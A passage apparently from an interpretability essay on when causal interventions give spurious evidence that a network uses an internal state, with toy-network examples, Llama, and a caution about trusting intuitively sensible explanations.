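We can still give a causal definition if we first specify the parts. An intervention gives spurious evidence that a network uses a state if, in ordinary runs, the difference it copies would not reach the output by the route through which the intervention changed the output. In the model with the extra neuron, a difference in g has no route to the output, and neither does a difference in h₁ in the three-unit network. The definition is much harder to apply to Llama, because nobody can trace every route through a model of that size and removal gives only indirect evidence about those routes.

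Meaning affects which explanations people are inclined to believe. A state that carries a ten looks credible because people add that way, while one that carries a seven looks absurd, even though the same method found both. Before accepting the sensible algorithm, researchers can check whether the same kind of map also fits a few absurd ones.
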